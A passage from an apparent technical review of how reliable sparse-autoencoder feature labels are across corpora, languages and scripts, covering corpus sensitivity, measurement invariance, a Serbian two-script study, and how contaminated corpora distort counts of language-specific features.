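| Choice of examples | 0.178 | 0.071 | −0.021 | −0.049 |
| Labelling model | 0.747 | 0.846 | 0.568 | 0.435 |
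| Wording of the label | 0.824 | 0.926 | 0.860 | 0.930 |

Detection was the most stable score overall, but its reliability across corpora was still poor. Its ICC was 0.151, which means that the variance within features was more than five times the variance between them. For fuzzing and purity, the ICC across corpora was between 0.02 and 0.12. Rewording a label affected scores much less than changing the corpus, except for fuzzing, which was unreliable throughout. Fuzzing scores on Pythia also averaged only 0.53 to 0.57 across the corpora, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so there was little real difference between features to measure.

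Most of this was not visible in the averages. Pythia's mean detection score was between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora. Paulo and colleagues' reassuring result about corpus choice, mentioned earlier, was also an average.

Part of the instability probably comes from the small size of the tests. Each detection score was based on 20 sequences, ten with high activation and ten with none. If a label's true accuracy is 66%, chance alone gives its score on such a test a standard deviation of about 0.1. The standard deviation of Pythia's detection scores on a single corpus was 0.09 to 0.14, so much of the difference between features could be noise. A larger test might well give a higher ICC.

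The simulation results for the choice of examples also look odd. Pythia's average over all features was 0.52 on one random draw and −0.12 on another, and Apertus averaged 0.46 and −0.13 on the same two draws. With well over a hundred features, independent draws should give nearly equal averages, so something in the set-up probably affected all the features in a draw at once. Average detection scores hardly changed between draws, so they are the safer basis for conclusions.

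#### Top-ten lists and missing features

Researchers often select the best-scoring features for closer study, so van der Ben and colleagues also compared the ten best-scoring features from different corpora. They report that for simulation scores, the overlap between the Pile and C4 was only 0.68 times what chance would produce, on both models. About 190 features per model were active in all four corpora, so two random lists of ten would share about half a feature on average. The full table gives averages over all pairs of corpora of 0.68 for Pythia and 0.97 for Apertus, with wide margins of error, so the overlap can fairly be described as about chance.

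Detection did better. The top tens from two corpora shared about two features on Pythia (4.3 times chance) and four on Apertus (9.2 times chance), so switching corpora would still replace most of the list.

Many features also had too few examples. On Pythia, 258 of the sampled features were active somewhere in the Pile text but only 215 in the Wikipedia text. When van der Ben and colleagues required ten active sequences per feature, the number of usable Apertus features fell from 264 to 130. Each corpus had about 320,000 tokens, more than three times as many as the 100,000-token dataset suggested earlier for low-resource languages, which a speaker could read in full.

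#### Similar labels and stable scores

Van der Ben and colleagues compared the labels themselves to look for such problems. They used a model that turns each label into a vector, so that labels with similar meanings should have a cosine similarity near 1. Labels from different corpora had an average similarity of 0.84 on Pythia and 0.82 on Apertus, so they appear to mostly agree.

But unrelated labels had similarity scores almost as high. One Apertus feature got labels about titles and headings on the Pile, the ends of phrases on C4, passive constructions with "by" on Wikipedia, and assembly code on GitHub, yet the average similarity of these four labels was 0.81. A Pythia feature got nearly identical labels about algebraic equations from five sets of examples (a similarity of 0.96), but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

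A third case, another Apertus feature, is more relevant to faulty text. Depending on the corpus, its label was about headings, the physical properties of objects, the attribution of statements, or assembly code, and the simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82. At most one of these labels can be a good general description of the feature, but each scored well on the corpus it came from. In the earlier example, the wrong label for the village stubs scored 95% for the same reason.

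A bad label can also come from a weak labelling model rather than from the text. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested labels by having a language model write new passages that fit each label and checking whether these activated the feature. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's default labels, written by the small model GPT-4o-mini, succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 39% for labels from GPT-5 and 40% for labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Labels from stronger models usually did better on the other layers and models tested too. It is therefore worth having a stronger model write a new label from the same examples before blaming the corpus for a poor one.

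### When a different label is right

Van der Ben and colleagues accept that labels and scores should sometimes change with the text, and that this explains some of their results. A feature for comments in computer code, for example, should have good examples on GitHub and poor ones on Wikipedia, so a low score on Wikipedia would be accurate. One Pythia feature had labels about bacteria and disease on three corpora and about computer viruses on GitHub, and it scored fairly well on all four. It probably responds to a broad idea of infection, and each corpus contains only part of that idea.

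They argue that specialisation can't explain everything, because the results also disagree between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. The Pile is more mixed than that, since it also includes code and academic papers, but their other results support the argument. With different examples from the same corpus, detection scores had an ICC of 0.178 on Pythia and 0.071 on Apertus, and no feature can specialise in one random draw. However, if scores are this unstable within one corpus, a low ICC across corpora may have little to do with the choice of corpus.

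The labels are better evidence than the scores that the choice of text matters. Labels from different corpora were less similar (0.84 and 0.82) than labels from random draws of one corpus (0.89 and 0.88), though this measure of similarity is crude. The same effect was clearer in the BERT and image experiments.

Testing each label on text from the other corpus is one way to separate specialisation from a wrong label. Van der Ben and colleagues wrote and scored a new label for each corpus, so they don't report how well a label from the Pile predicts activations on Wikipedia. Suppose a feature is labelled "population figures for villages" on encyclopedia stubs and "the ending that means 'in'" on news articles. If it responds to the ending, the second label will also predict its activations on the stubs, but the first will fail on the news. If each label works only on its own corpus, the feature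 may have two uses. If both labels fail on the other corpus and do little better than chance on new passages from their own, they are probably wrong.

### The experiment that is still needed

None of these studies varies the quality of text in a low-resource language. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared different kinds of English, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared images, and Kissane and colleagues changed the SAE's training data. Van der Ben and colleagues came closest, because Apertus was trained on text that includes Romansh, a small language spoken in Switzerland. But they probed it with the same four general corpora they used for Pythia. The claim that boilerplate or text in the wrong language spoils labels in a low-resource language therefore rests on the arithmetic of top examples and on evidence from other settings.

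A direct experiment would be fairly cheap, since Andrylie and colleagues spent about $50 on labelling and scoring 540 features. A researcher could label an SAE's features for Cebuano, for example, once from a random sample of the raw Cebuano Wikipedia, which has millions of bot-written articles, and once from a cleaned sample of the same size. Labelling them again from a second random sample of the raw text would show how much the labels vary between samples of the same quality. All three sets of labels would then be tested on several hundred passages that a speaker had chosen from other sources. If the labels from the cleaned text did no better than the others, cleaning a probe dataset would matter less than the calculation at the start of this section suggests.

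## Testing whether a label holds in other languages and scripts

Even a label based on clean text may hold only in the language of its examples. Suppose a feature gets the label "mice" because its ten strongest examples, all in English, mention mice. Someone who wants to use the feature to find Amharic passages about mice needs to know whether it is active on those too. Psychologists have the same problem when they translate a questionnaire. If Norwegians score higher than Koreans on an anxiety scale, the Norwegians may be more anxious, or the Norwegian wording may produce higher scores from equally anxious people.

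### Measurement invariance and its levels

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defines measurement invariance by the equation

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w),$$

where $x$ is the reading, $w$ the underlying quantity, $v$ the group, and $F$ the distribution of readings. Once we know how much of the quantity is there, knowing the group doesn't change which readings to expect. For a feature, the reading is its activation, the quantity is the amount of the concept in a passage, and the group is the language. An English and an Amharic passage that are equally about mice should have the same chance of producing any given activation. One language may still have more passages about mice than the other.

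Invariance between two groups doesn't guarantee invariance between their subgroups. Meredith notes that a test can work the same way for men and women but differently once they are divided by age. Similarly, a feature could pass an invariance test on English and Serbian as a whole but respond differently to Serbian's two scripts.

To test for invariance, researchers usually assume that the reading depends on the concept in a straight line, plus noise:

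$$a = \tau_g + \lambda_g\,\xi + \varepsilon.$$

Here $a$ is the activation in language $g$, $\xi$ is the amount of the concept, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The intercept $\tau_g$ is the average activation when the concept is absent. The loading $\lambda_g$ is how much activation each unit of the concept adds. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) calls the loading the "signal" in the reading. The levels of invariance differ in how many parts of this equation must be the same in every language.

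| Level | What must be equal | What it means for a feature labelled "mice" |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which features respond to the concept | It responds to mice in both languages, perhaps by different amounts |
| Metric | Loadings too | Extra mouse content adds the same activation in both |
| Scalar | Intercepts too | Passages equally about mice have the same average activation |
| Strict | The spread of the noise too | Activations also vary equally around that average |

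For survey questions, *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains that metric invariance lets researchers compare how a concept relates to other variables across groups. For a feature, one such relationship could be whether activation rises with the number of times a passage mentions mice. Comparing average levels across groups requires scalar invariance.

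A test question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument* links unequal intercepts to "uniform" DIF and unequal loadings to "non-uniform" DIF. If a mouse feature's intercept is 2 lower in Amharic, its activation is 2 lower regardless of how much of the passage is about mice. If the loading is lower, the gap grows as more of the passage is about mice.

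### Why the threshold matters

An SAE feature has the same threshold in every language, so a modest difference in the intercept between languages can cause a large difference in how often the feature is active.

Suppose the threshold is 10 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. On passages with the same amount of the concept, the activation before thresholding averages 13 in English and 11 in Amharic. The miss rate, the share of these passages on which the feature fails to activate, is

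$$P(a < 10) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{10-\mu}{2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the average and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 6.7% for English and 30.9% for Amharic. The average fell by only 15%, but misses became more than four times as common.

The top examples would hardly show this. When the feature is active, its activation averages 13.3 in English and 12.0 in Amharic, so a labelling model would get strong examples in both languages. The effect of a given gap also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 6, the miss rates would be 0.02% in English and 0.6% in Amharic.

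Unequal noise has a similar effect. If the average were 13 in both languages but the standard deviation were 4 in Amharic, Amharic's miss rate would be 23%. Meredith considers test answers of this kind, where an unseen continuous response becomes a "yes" once it passes a cutoff. Under the usual assumptions of one underlying quantity and normal noise, the answers behave identically in every group only if the continuous response meets the strict level. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) simulated the consequences for questionnaires. When only the noise differed between groups, comparing average scores could produce false positives 19.5% of the time, against a usual target of 5%.

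A perfectly invariant feature could also produce the same miss rates. If the Amharic passages contained less about mice, their average could be 11 because $\xi$ was lower. A test of invariance therefore needs texts that match in content, since comparing activation rates on two unrelated corpora provides little evidence.

### Shared features in English, Russian and Serbian

Karne's study of Serbian uses matched texts in two scripts, both of which Serbian speakers use. Karne points out that experiments that transliterate other languages into Latin letters often produce text that a model has rarely seen.

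Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+ in English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic and converted the Serbian into Latin script. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased each English sentence and translated the paraphrase into the other two languages. Native speakers checked the results and corrected the bad ones. Karne also paired every sentence with an unrelated one of similar length in the same language and script, then ran all 3,600 texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which of the 16,384 features in each layer's SAE were active on the last token.

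The first part of the study measured how far two texts' active features overlapped, using Jaccard similarity. The table gives averages over all layers.

| What differs between the two texts | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (an English sentence and its paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language only (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
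| All of these and meaning (English and an unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 |

At layer 31, a text had about 22 active features, so an overlap of 0.39 means an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share 12 or 13 features, compared with about five for unrelated sentences. The overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Karne found the same general pattern in two smaller Gemma models and in Llama 3.1 8B.

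This is good evidence that some features respond to meaning in more than one language. It doesn't show that any particular feature does, or that its label is right, because two sentences can share half their features and still differ in the one a researcher cares about.

### Miss rates in two scripts

The second part tested individual features at the four layers for which Neuronpedia had labels. Karne paired a feature with a sentence if the feature was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. The labels were written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Karne had another model sort them, keeping the two thirds that described content and dropping those about spelling, formatting or a particular language. This left 1,392 feature-sentence pairs at layer 53. If a label such as "mice" describes a feature fully, the feature should also be active on other versions of the same sentence.

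| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |
| 95% interval at layer 53 | 5.8–9.0% | 13.3–17.6% | 22.1–29.6% | 30.7–38.6% |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian was about four times that for English paraphrases. The two Serbian scripts had nearly equal miss rates at layer 16, but by layer 53 the Cyrillic rate was 1.35 times the Latin one (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48). A feature labelled "musical instruments" was active on a sentence about pushing and pulling a bow in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The reverse also occurred, with a feature labelled "diseases and conditions" missing only the Latin version of a sentence about infectious diseases.

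Labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave nearly the same ratio between scripts. The gap also appeared in every group of topics Karne checked, so topic-specific causes, such as unusual spellings of foreign names in political news, can't explain all of it. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, late-layer features missed 49% of the Latin versions and 58% of the Cyrillic ones, but only 6% of the English paraphrases.

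The ranking of the four columns probably matches how common each form is on the web, and Karne suggests that features work best on the forms a model has seen most. That is plausible, but three languages are too few to test it. Serbian is also related to Russian and has far more text than most low-resource languages, so the rates could be much worse for a language like Quechua, though nobody has measured them.

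### Other explanations for the misses

Part of the gap between languages comes from the way Karne chose the features. Each had to be active on an English and a Russian version of the sentence, which gives rewordings in those languages an advantage over Serbian. Suppose some features are active on 80% of the relevant sentences in each of the three languages, independently across languages. If a feature that is active on an English sentence is also active on its paraphrase 90% of the time, the miss rate will be 10% in English and 20% in Serbian, even though the features work equally well in both. Karne therefore treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. Choosing features on Serbian and Russian sentences and testing them on English would show how much of the difference remains.

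The comparison between scripts is safer because the selection used neither Serbian version, and its anchors were English, in Latin script, and Russian, in Cyrillic. Both Serbian versions also contain the same words and any translation errors.

Poor paraphrases are a less likely explanation. Although native speakers accepted only 70.7% of the Serbian paraphrases unchanged, compared with 96.0% of the English ones, the Serbian rates in the table come from the FLORES+ translations. When Karne used the checked paraphrases instead, the layer-53 rates were almost the same, at 24.8% for Latin and 33.6% for Cyrillic. Nobody in the study rated the FLORES+ translations, so awkward Serbian in them could still account for some of the gap between Serbian and English.

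Karne also read the features only on the last token, which is usually a full stop. A feature could be active on the Serbian word for "mice" but inactive by the end of the sentence, which would count as a miss. Neuronpedia's labels describe the text around a feature's peaks, wherever they occur, so they don't clearly predict activity on a full stop. For the overlap measure, Karne tried taking each feature's maximum over the sentence, but the overlaps were then close to 1 and no longer cleanly separated related sentences from unrelated ones. The maximum would still be a fairer test of a single label's miss rate.

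The same Serbian text also needs about 15% more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin letters. Karne found only a weak correlation (−0.17) between the difference in token count and the overlap between scripts. That calculation averaged over all layers, so it doesn't rule out an effect on the misses at layer 53, where the gap between scripts was largest.

A miss doesn't show that the model failed to capture the sentence's meaning, because another feature may represent the same content. If "musical instruments" is inactive, a broader feature for music might be active instead, which Karne lists as a limitation. This matters a lot for claims about what the model represents, but less for a monitor built on the one feature, which will miss the sentence either way.

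The most serious problem is that many of the missed sentences didn't contain the labelled concept. Karne checked 60 misses by hand. The label described the feature's top examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. This is hardly a failure to detect emergency preparedness, since the label didn't fit the sentence in English either.

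These misses can't simply be subtracted, because calculating the label's miss rate also requires knowing how often the concept was present when the feature was active in Serbian, which Karne didn't check. The 58% is also rough because one person made the judgements and could see which script each miss came from.

The labels had little influence on the result at layer 53. When Karne kept every feature, regardless of its label, the miss rate for Serbian Latin was 24.3% instead of 25.6%. The rates measure how consistently the features respond more than how well the labels describe them.

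### Narrow labels and narrow features

Karne used each feature's existing Neuronpedia label and didn't write new ones from Serbian examples, so the study can't distinguish between two problems. A feature labeled "mice" may respond to mice only in some languages. The label is then too broad, and rewriting it won't make the feature active in Serbian. Or the feature may respond to something that usually accompanies mice in English, such as reports of animal experiments. It may then respond just as consistently in Serbian, and a better label would predict when.

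A relabelling experiment could separate them. A researcher would take a few hundred features, including some chosen because they are active in Serbian, and have the same model label each feature three times, once from English examples, once from Serbian examples in both scripts, and once from a second set of English examples. The second English set is a control, since van der Ben and colleagues found that labels and scores can change with the choice of examples alone. Each set should have the same number of examples and the same mix of genres. The researcher would then test every label on new passages in English and in both Serbian scripts, with speakers marking where each labelled concept occurs.

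| Result on new passages | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The Serbian label predicts activity well in both languages, and the English label only in English | The original label was too narrow or named the wrong concept |
| The English label works in English, but the feature is mostly inactive on the same content in Serbian | The feature is narrow |
| Each label works only in its own language | The feature does different things in the two languages |
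| The two English labels disagree as much as the English and Serbian ones | The labelling method is too unstable to tell |

Looking at activations before thresholding, which the SAE's encoder computes for every feature, would also help. If the activations on the missed Serbian sentences fall just short of the threshold, as in the worked example, the feature still responds but more weakly. If they are no higher than on unrelated sentences, the feature probably doesn't respond to that content in Serbian at all, which would be a failure at the configural level.

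Karne's data show roughly how many activations are close to the threshold. At layer 31, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, and 11.6% of active features were within 10% of theirs. If all activations fell by 10%, slightly more than a tenth of the active features would switch off. A 40% fall would switch off about half. A small drop across all features could therefore explain some extra misses at that layer, but larger gaps would require bigger drops in at least some features.

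### How much invariance a claim needs

Psychologists disagree about whether comparisons need strict invariance. Wu, Li and Zumbo consider it necessary for comparing what a test measures in different groups. But Tse and colleagues reviewed 31 studies that tested invariance for questions with a few answer options, and 58% of them never tested for strict invariance.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) argue in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite* that comparisons can be meaningful without invariance. When invariance fails, they say, researchers can define the comparison in several ways, and no statistical method can choose the right one for them. A researcher studying features, for example, could compare two languages on all the features or only on those that behave alike in both, and either comparison could be useful.

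Researchers also disagree about what a failed test means. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) studied international value surveys in *Non-invariance?* and concluded that much of the apparent failure comes from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. If nearly everyone in one country answers 9 or 10 out of 10, the answers have little room to vary, so the questions will seem to relate to one another differently there. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of the arguments are wrong, conceptually and statistically. They particularly object to treating a value as something researchers build by adding up answers, instead of something that causes the answers. Welzel and two co-authors maintain in a rejoinder, *Against the mainstream*, that the standard tests are inconclusive when group averages differ.

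SAE activations also have a fixed end, because they can't fall below zero. If a set of Amharic passages rarely mentions mice, most of a mouse feature's activations will be zero and its loading will look low, even if the feature is invariant. Interpretability researchers can avoid much of this problem by translating passages, which keeps their content nearly the same. Survey researchers can't match people in this way, because they can't observe how anxious a person is.

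How much invariance a feature needs depends on its use. At layer 53, Karne's features were active on 65% of the Serbian Cyrillic versions but on only 4% of unrelated Cyrillic sentences. These rates are quite good for finding passages to read, even though the features miss about a third of the relevant ones.

The same features would give misleading comparisons of how common a topic is across languages. Suppose 10% of sentences in both English and Serbian are about the topic. At the rates for English paraphrases (93%) and unrelated English sentences (5.5%), the feature would be active on 14.2% of English sentences, compared with 9.9% of Serbian Cyrillic sentences. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the topic is about 30% less common in Serbian.

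Even scalar invariance may be too weak for comparing individual passages. Sočan's *Beyond Scalar Invariance* shows that two people from different groups with the same test score can have different expected levels of the trait, because the score is partly noise. Likewise, if mice are a rare topic in an Amharic corpus, a borderline activation there is more likely to be a false alarm than the same activation in an English corpus about laboratory animals. Sočan adds that the effect can be small when scores are reliable.

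Tests of language models themselves also show that only some comparisons hold when the language changes. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measured cultural values in twenty models and gave eleven of them the same questions in Russian. The ranking of the models broadly held across languages, topics and other conditions, although scores could move by more than 20% of the scale. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) found a less stable ranking with a political questionnaire. Of the ten possible pairs among five models, four or five changed order when the questions were in Spanish or French instead of English, though some of those pairs had been close to begin with. A researcher who wants to rank features by how strongly they respond to a concept would therefore have to check the ranking in each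 language.

### What happens to benchmark questions

Item response theory offers another way to test invariance. It models the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d\,(s-b)}}$$

Here $s$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $d$ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993) compared this approach with the straight-line model on mood ratings from Minnesota and China. This approach suits on/off data, so it could also work for features. Each feature would be a question, each passage would be a test-taker, and an activation would count as a correct answer. Discrimination would then correspond to the loading.

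Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied the theory to translated benchmarks, with about a hundred language models as the test-takers. They used mathematics problems in 11 languages (MGSM) and general-knowledge questions in seven (Global MMLU). On the mathematics problems, agreement between the difficulty rankings in different languages was 0.53, where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement on discrimination was only 0.19. Within one language, discrimination estimates from different halves of the models agreed well, so noise alone doesn't explain the low figure.

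They then tested each question for DIF relative to English. A language can be harder overall without any single question being biased, so they first aligned the difficulty scales using the quarter of the questions whose rank changed least across languages. On average, 48.3% of the remaining mathematics problems and 31.8% of the general-knowledge questions showed DIF. The highest rate for general knowledge was 69%, in Swahili.

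Faulty translations must explain some of this, and all the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. Still, Dhar and colleagues found that the trouble was concentrated in particular questions, not spread evenly across a language. If features behave the same way, multiplying every feature's count by one correction factor for Swahili would fix some labels and make others worse. Each feature that matters to a conclusion needs its own test.

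Karne's 1,392 pairs at layer 53 come from 555 features, which is about two and a half sentences per feature. That is enough to estimate an average miss rate, but not to tell whether an individual label, such as "mice", holds in Serbian.

### A procedure for one label

To test a single label, a researcher needs many passages about one concept and a way to tell a language gap from the effect of rewording. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) is a useful example. It audited stereotype scores for ten language models in English and seven other languages, and measured how far the scores moved when the English items were only reworded. Rewording typically produced a gap of 0.008. Scores fell by 0.007 in Spanish, no more than with rewording, but by 0.030 in Hindi. A check of all the translations showed that the faithful ones alone produced nearly the same drop as the full set, so translation errors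 weren't the main cause.

The same approach could test whether the label "mice" holds in Amharic.

1. Collect matched texts. Bilingual speakers prepare 200 passages that mention mice and 200 that don't, each in both languages. About half should start out in Amharic, since passages that all began in English would keep English subjects and phrasing. Speakers decide whether the concept is present without seeing the activations, which avoids favouring the language used to choose the feature.
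2. Paraphrase every passage within its own language. The difference between originals and paraphrases is the floor, the gap that appears when the language stays the same.
3. Run all the passages through the model, and store each feature's highest activation in the passage, both before and after thresholding.
4. Calculate the miss rate on the passages about mice and the false-alarm rate on the others, with intervals. Do this separately for each script or variety.
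5. Check that the test would detect a real gap. Kumar added artificial shifts of known size and found that the test caught 94% of shifts of 0.06 but only 19% of shifts of 0.02. Here, the researcher could subtract a fixed amount from the English activations before thresholding and see whether the test notices.

Suppose the feature misses 16 of the 200 English originals, 20 of the English paraphrases and 60 of the Amharic originals. The miss rates are 8% (95% interval 5–13%), 10% (7–15%) and 30% (24–37%). Because the passages are matched, the researcher can also calculate an interval for the difference between the languages. If the feature misses 52 passages only in Amharic, 8 only in English and 8 in both, the difference is 22 percentage points (interval 15–29), well above the two-point increase from rewording the English passages.

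Finding 200 matched passages about mice may be unrealistic for a small language. With 40 passages, 12 misses would give an interval from 18% to 45%, which is wide but enough to show that the feature is unreliable. A study that pools many features should instead calculate its intervals by resampling whole features, as Karne did, because results from the same feature aren't independent.

The result determines what the label may claim.

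| Result in Amharic | What the label may claim |
|---|---|
| The interval for the language gap lies within a margin set in advance, such as 5 points, and false alarms are similar | "Mice", in English and Amharic |
| More misses, but far more activity on passages about mice than on others | "Mice", with the Amharic miss rate; suitable for searching, not for comparing counts |
| No more activity on passages about mice than on others | "Mice in English text" |
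| Activity follows some other concept | A separate Amharic label, tested on new passages |
| The intervals are too wide to choose | "Mice", tested only in English |

The feature in the example would probably belong in the second row, as long as its false-alarm rate was low. If the Amharic passages all came from news sites, the label should include that too.

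## How bad text distorts claims about shared and language-specific features

Researchers also count features to draw conclusions about whole languages. They might report that a model has forty features specific to Hindi, or that it handles a small language mainly with the features of a larger one. They get these counts by running a corpus for each language through the model and comparing how often each feature is active. If most of the small language's corpus is in the larger language, they are largely comparing the larger language with itself.

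### Language-specific neurons

The usual measure is language activation probability entropy (LAPE). Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through models such as Llama 2 and recorded the share of tokens on which each neuron was active. If $p_k$ is that share in language $k$, then

$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k.$$

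The entropy is low when nearly all of a neuron's activity is in one language. With two languages, a neuron active on 60% of tokens in one and 2% in the other has an entropy of 0.14. A neuron equally active in both has the maximum entropy, 0.69.

Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided they also passed an activity threshold in at least one language. For Llama 2 70B, the threshold was activity on more than 51.5% of tokens, and about 23,000 neurons remained for seven languages. Switching off the neurons for one language mostly harmed performance in that language. GPT-4 rated the model's Chinese answers 4.30 out of 10 normally and 2.46 without the Chinese neurons, while the French rating fell only from 4.19 to 3.56.

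This is good evidence that the neurons matter, but the number per language is harder to interpret. The 1% cut fixes the total in advance, so one language can gain neurons just because another loses them. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) also warns that LAPE depends heavily on its thresholds.

Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other six languages. They speculate that a model dominated by English needs fewer neurons to support it. English text in the other corpora could produce the same pattern. Suppose an English neuron is active on 60% of English tokens and 2% of tokens in the other six languages, which gives an entropy of 0.75. If 5% of each of the other corpora is in English, the neuron's entropy rises to 1.22, and it may no longer be among the lowest 1%. *LangFIR* (2026),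 using a different method, also finds the fewest features for English and suggests that general concepts have become entangled with English.

### Language-specific SAE features

Andrylie and colleagues adapted the method to SAE features as SAE-LAPE. Their SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B allow only 32 of 131,072 features to be active on a token, so most features are active very rarely. The original activity threshold, the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, would have been 0.0007 and would have excluded almost nothing, so they used three rules instead.

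1. The feature must be active on more than 10% of the tokens in at least one language's corpus.
2. It must be active in at least 98% of the examples in that corpus.
3. It belongs to every language in which its activation probability is at least half of its highest one. If there is only one such language, the feature is language-specific. Otherwise it is shared.

Under these rules, 540 of about two million features were language-specific, mostly in the middle and late layers, and 503 were shared. Features shared by nine or more of the 15 languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. The 540 include only frequent features, so a feature for a single Korean verb ending would fail the first rule, however specific it was to Korean.

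Andrylie and colleagues then tested whether the features influence the model. Suppressing the features for one language made the model worse at predicting text in that language but affected other languages relatively little. When they amplified the features and let the model write without a prompt, it often switched to the target language, though stronger amplification produced more incoherent text. Changing the English features, however, had little effect.

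They also built a language identifier that counts how often each language's features are active and picks the language with the highest count. On paragraphs from WiLI-2018, a separate test set, the Llama version did slightly worse than the standard tool fastText, and results for Gemma 2 were more mixed. The identifier tends to favour languages with more features and can never pick a language that has none.

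### What contamination does to the counts

Suppose the corpus for a small language K contains text in a larger language H, while H's own corpus is clean. If $m$ is the contamination rate, the activation probability that a researcher measures for K is

$$p_K^{\text{measured}} = (1-m)\,p_K + m\,p_H,$$

where $p_K$ and $p_H$ are the feature's true activation probabilities in the two languages.

The unfiltered web corpora of some small languages exceed $m = 0.9$. At that rate, a true K feature that is active on 60% of tokens in K and 2% in H has a measured value in K of 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.078. This is below 10%, so the first rule discards it. A true H feature with these rates reversed has a measured value in K of 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.542. This is more than half of its 0.60 rate in H, so the third rule classifies it as shared.

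Both errors lead to the same false conclusion, that K has no features of its own and the model processes it with H's features. That conclusion would sound plausible, especially if K and H are related. The contamination also removes features from H's list, because they no longer count as specific to H.

The 98% rule fails at a much lower contamination rate. The examples in the published study average about 40 tokens. If activations are independent from token to token, the K feature is almost certain to be active somewhere in an example that is really in K. In an example in H, the chance that it is active at least once is

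$$1 - 0.98^{40} = 0.554.$$

It is therefore inactive on 44.6% of the wrong-language examples. Under the rule, it can be inactive on at most 2% of all examples, so the limit is $m = 0.02/0.446$, or about 4.5%.

| Contamination of K's corpus | K feature: share of tokens | K feature: share of examples | H feature: share of tokens in K's corpus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 100% | 0.02 | Both correct |
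| 5% | 0.571 | 97.8% | 0.049 | K feature lost |
| 50% | 0.31 | 77.7% | 0.31 | K feature lost, H feature "shared" |
| 90% | 0.078 | 59.9% | 0.542 | K feature lost, H feature "shared" |

At 5% contamination, the researcher would find too few features for K, but the H features would begin to look shared only at about 48%. As contamination rises, the feature count for a small language therefore becomes too low long before language-specific features begin to look shared.

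Activations usually come in clusters, so the 98% rule tolerates even less contamination. A feature for K's grammar would probably not activate at all on most passages in H. If it activates on none of them, 2% contamination is enough to reach the limit, even with longer passages.

Andrylie and colleagues used the curated collections FLORES+, PAWS-X and XNLI in 15 widely used languages, and nothing suggests that their text was in the wrong language. Text in the wrong language would become a problem if someone applied the same thresholds to a web corpus for a low-resource language.

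Looser thresholds would help with the lost features. In *LangFIR*, which identifies features from about 100 sentences per language, the number of features found was stable once the threshold reached 0.8. If the same is true of SAE-LAPE, a researcher could require activity in 80% of examples instead of 98% and tolerate at least 20% contamination. A researcher could also compare whole distributions of activations, as *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) does. But that paper uses 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia per language, and contamination would mix the two languages' distributions too.

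### When the genre looks like the language

Boilerplate can make a feature look language-specific when it has nothing to do with the language. Suppose 99% of the passages in K's corpus are village stubs, and a feature responds to population statistics in any language. It is active on 30% of tokens in every stub and 2% of tokens in other text. Its measured value is about 0.30 in K and 0.02 in the other languages, so it counts as a K feature under all three rules.

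Suppressing the feature would even make the model worse at predicting K's corpus, because the stubs are full of statistics. The mistake would show up only on other kinds of text in K.

The published corpora also differ in genre, though far less. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup it took over from the original study. Korean and Japanese text came from FLORES+ and PAWS-X, Hindi and Thai text from FLORES+ and XNLI, and Italian and Portuguese text from FLORES+ alone. The training portions of PAWS-X and XNLI are machine translations in every language except English.

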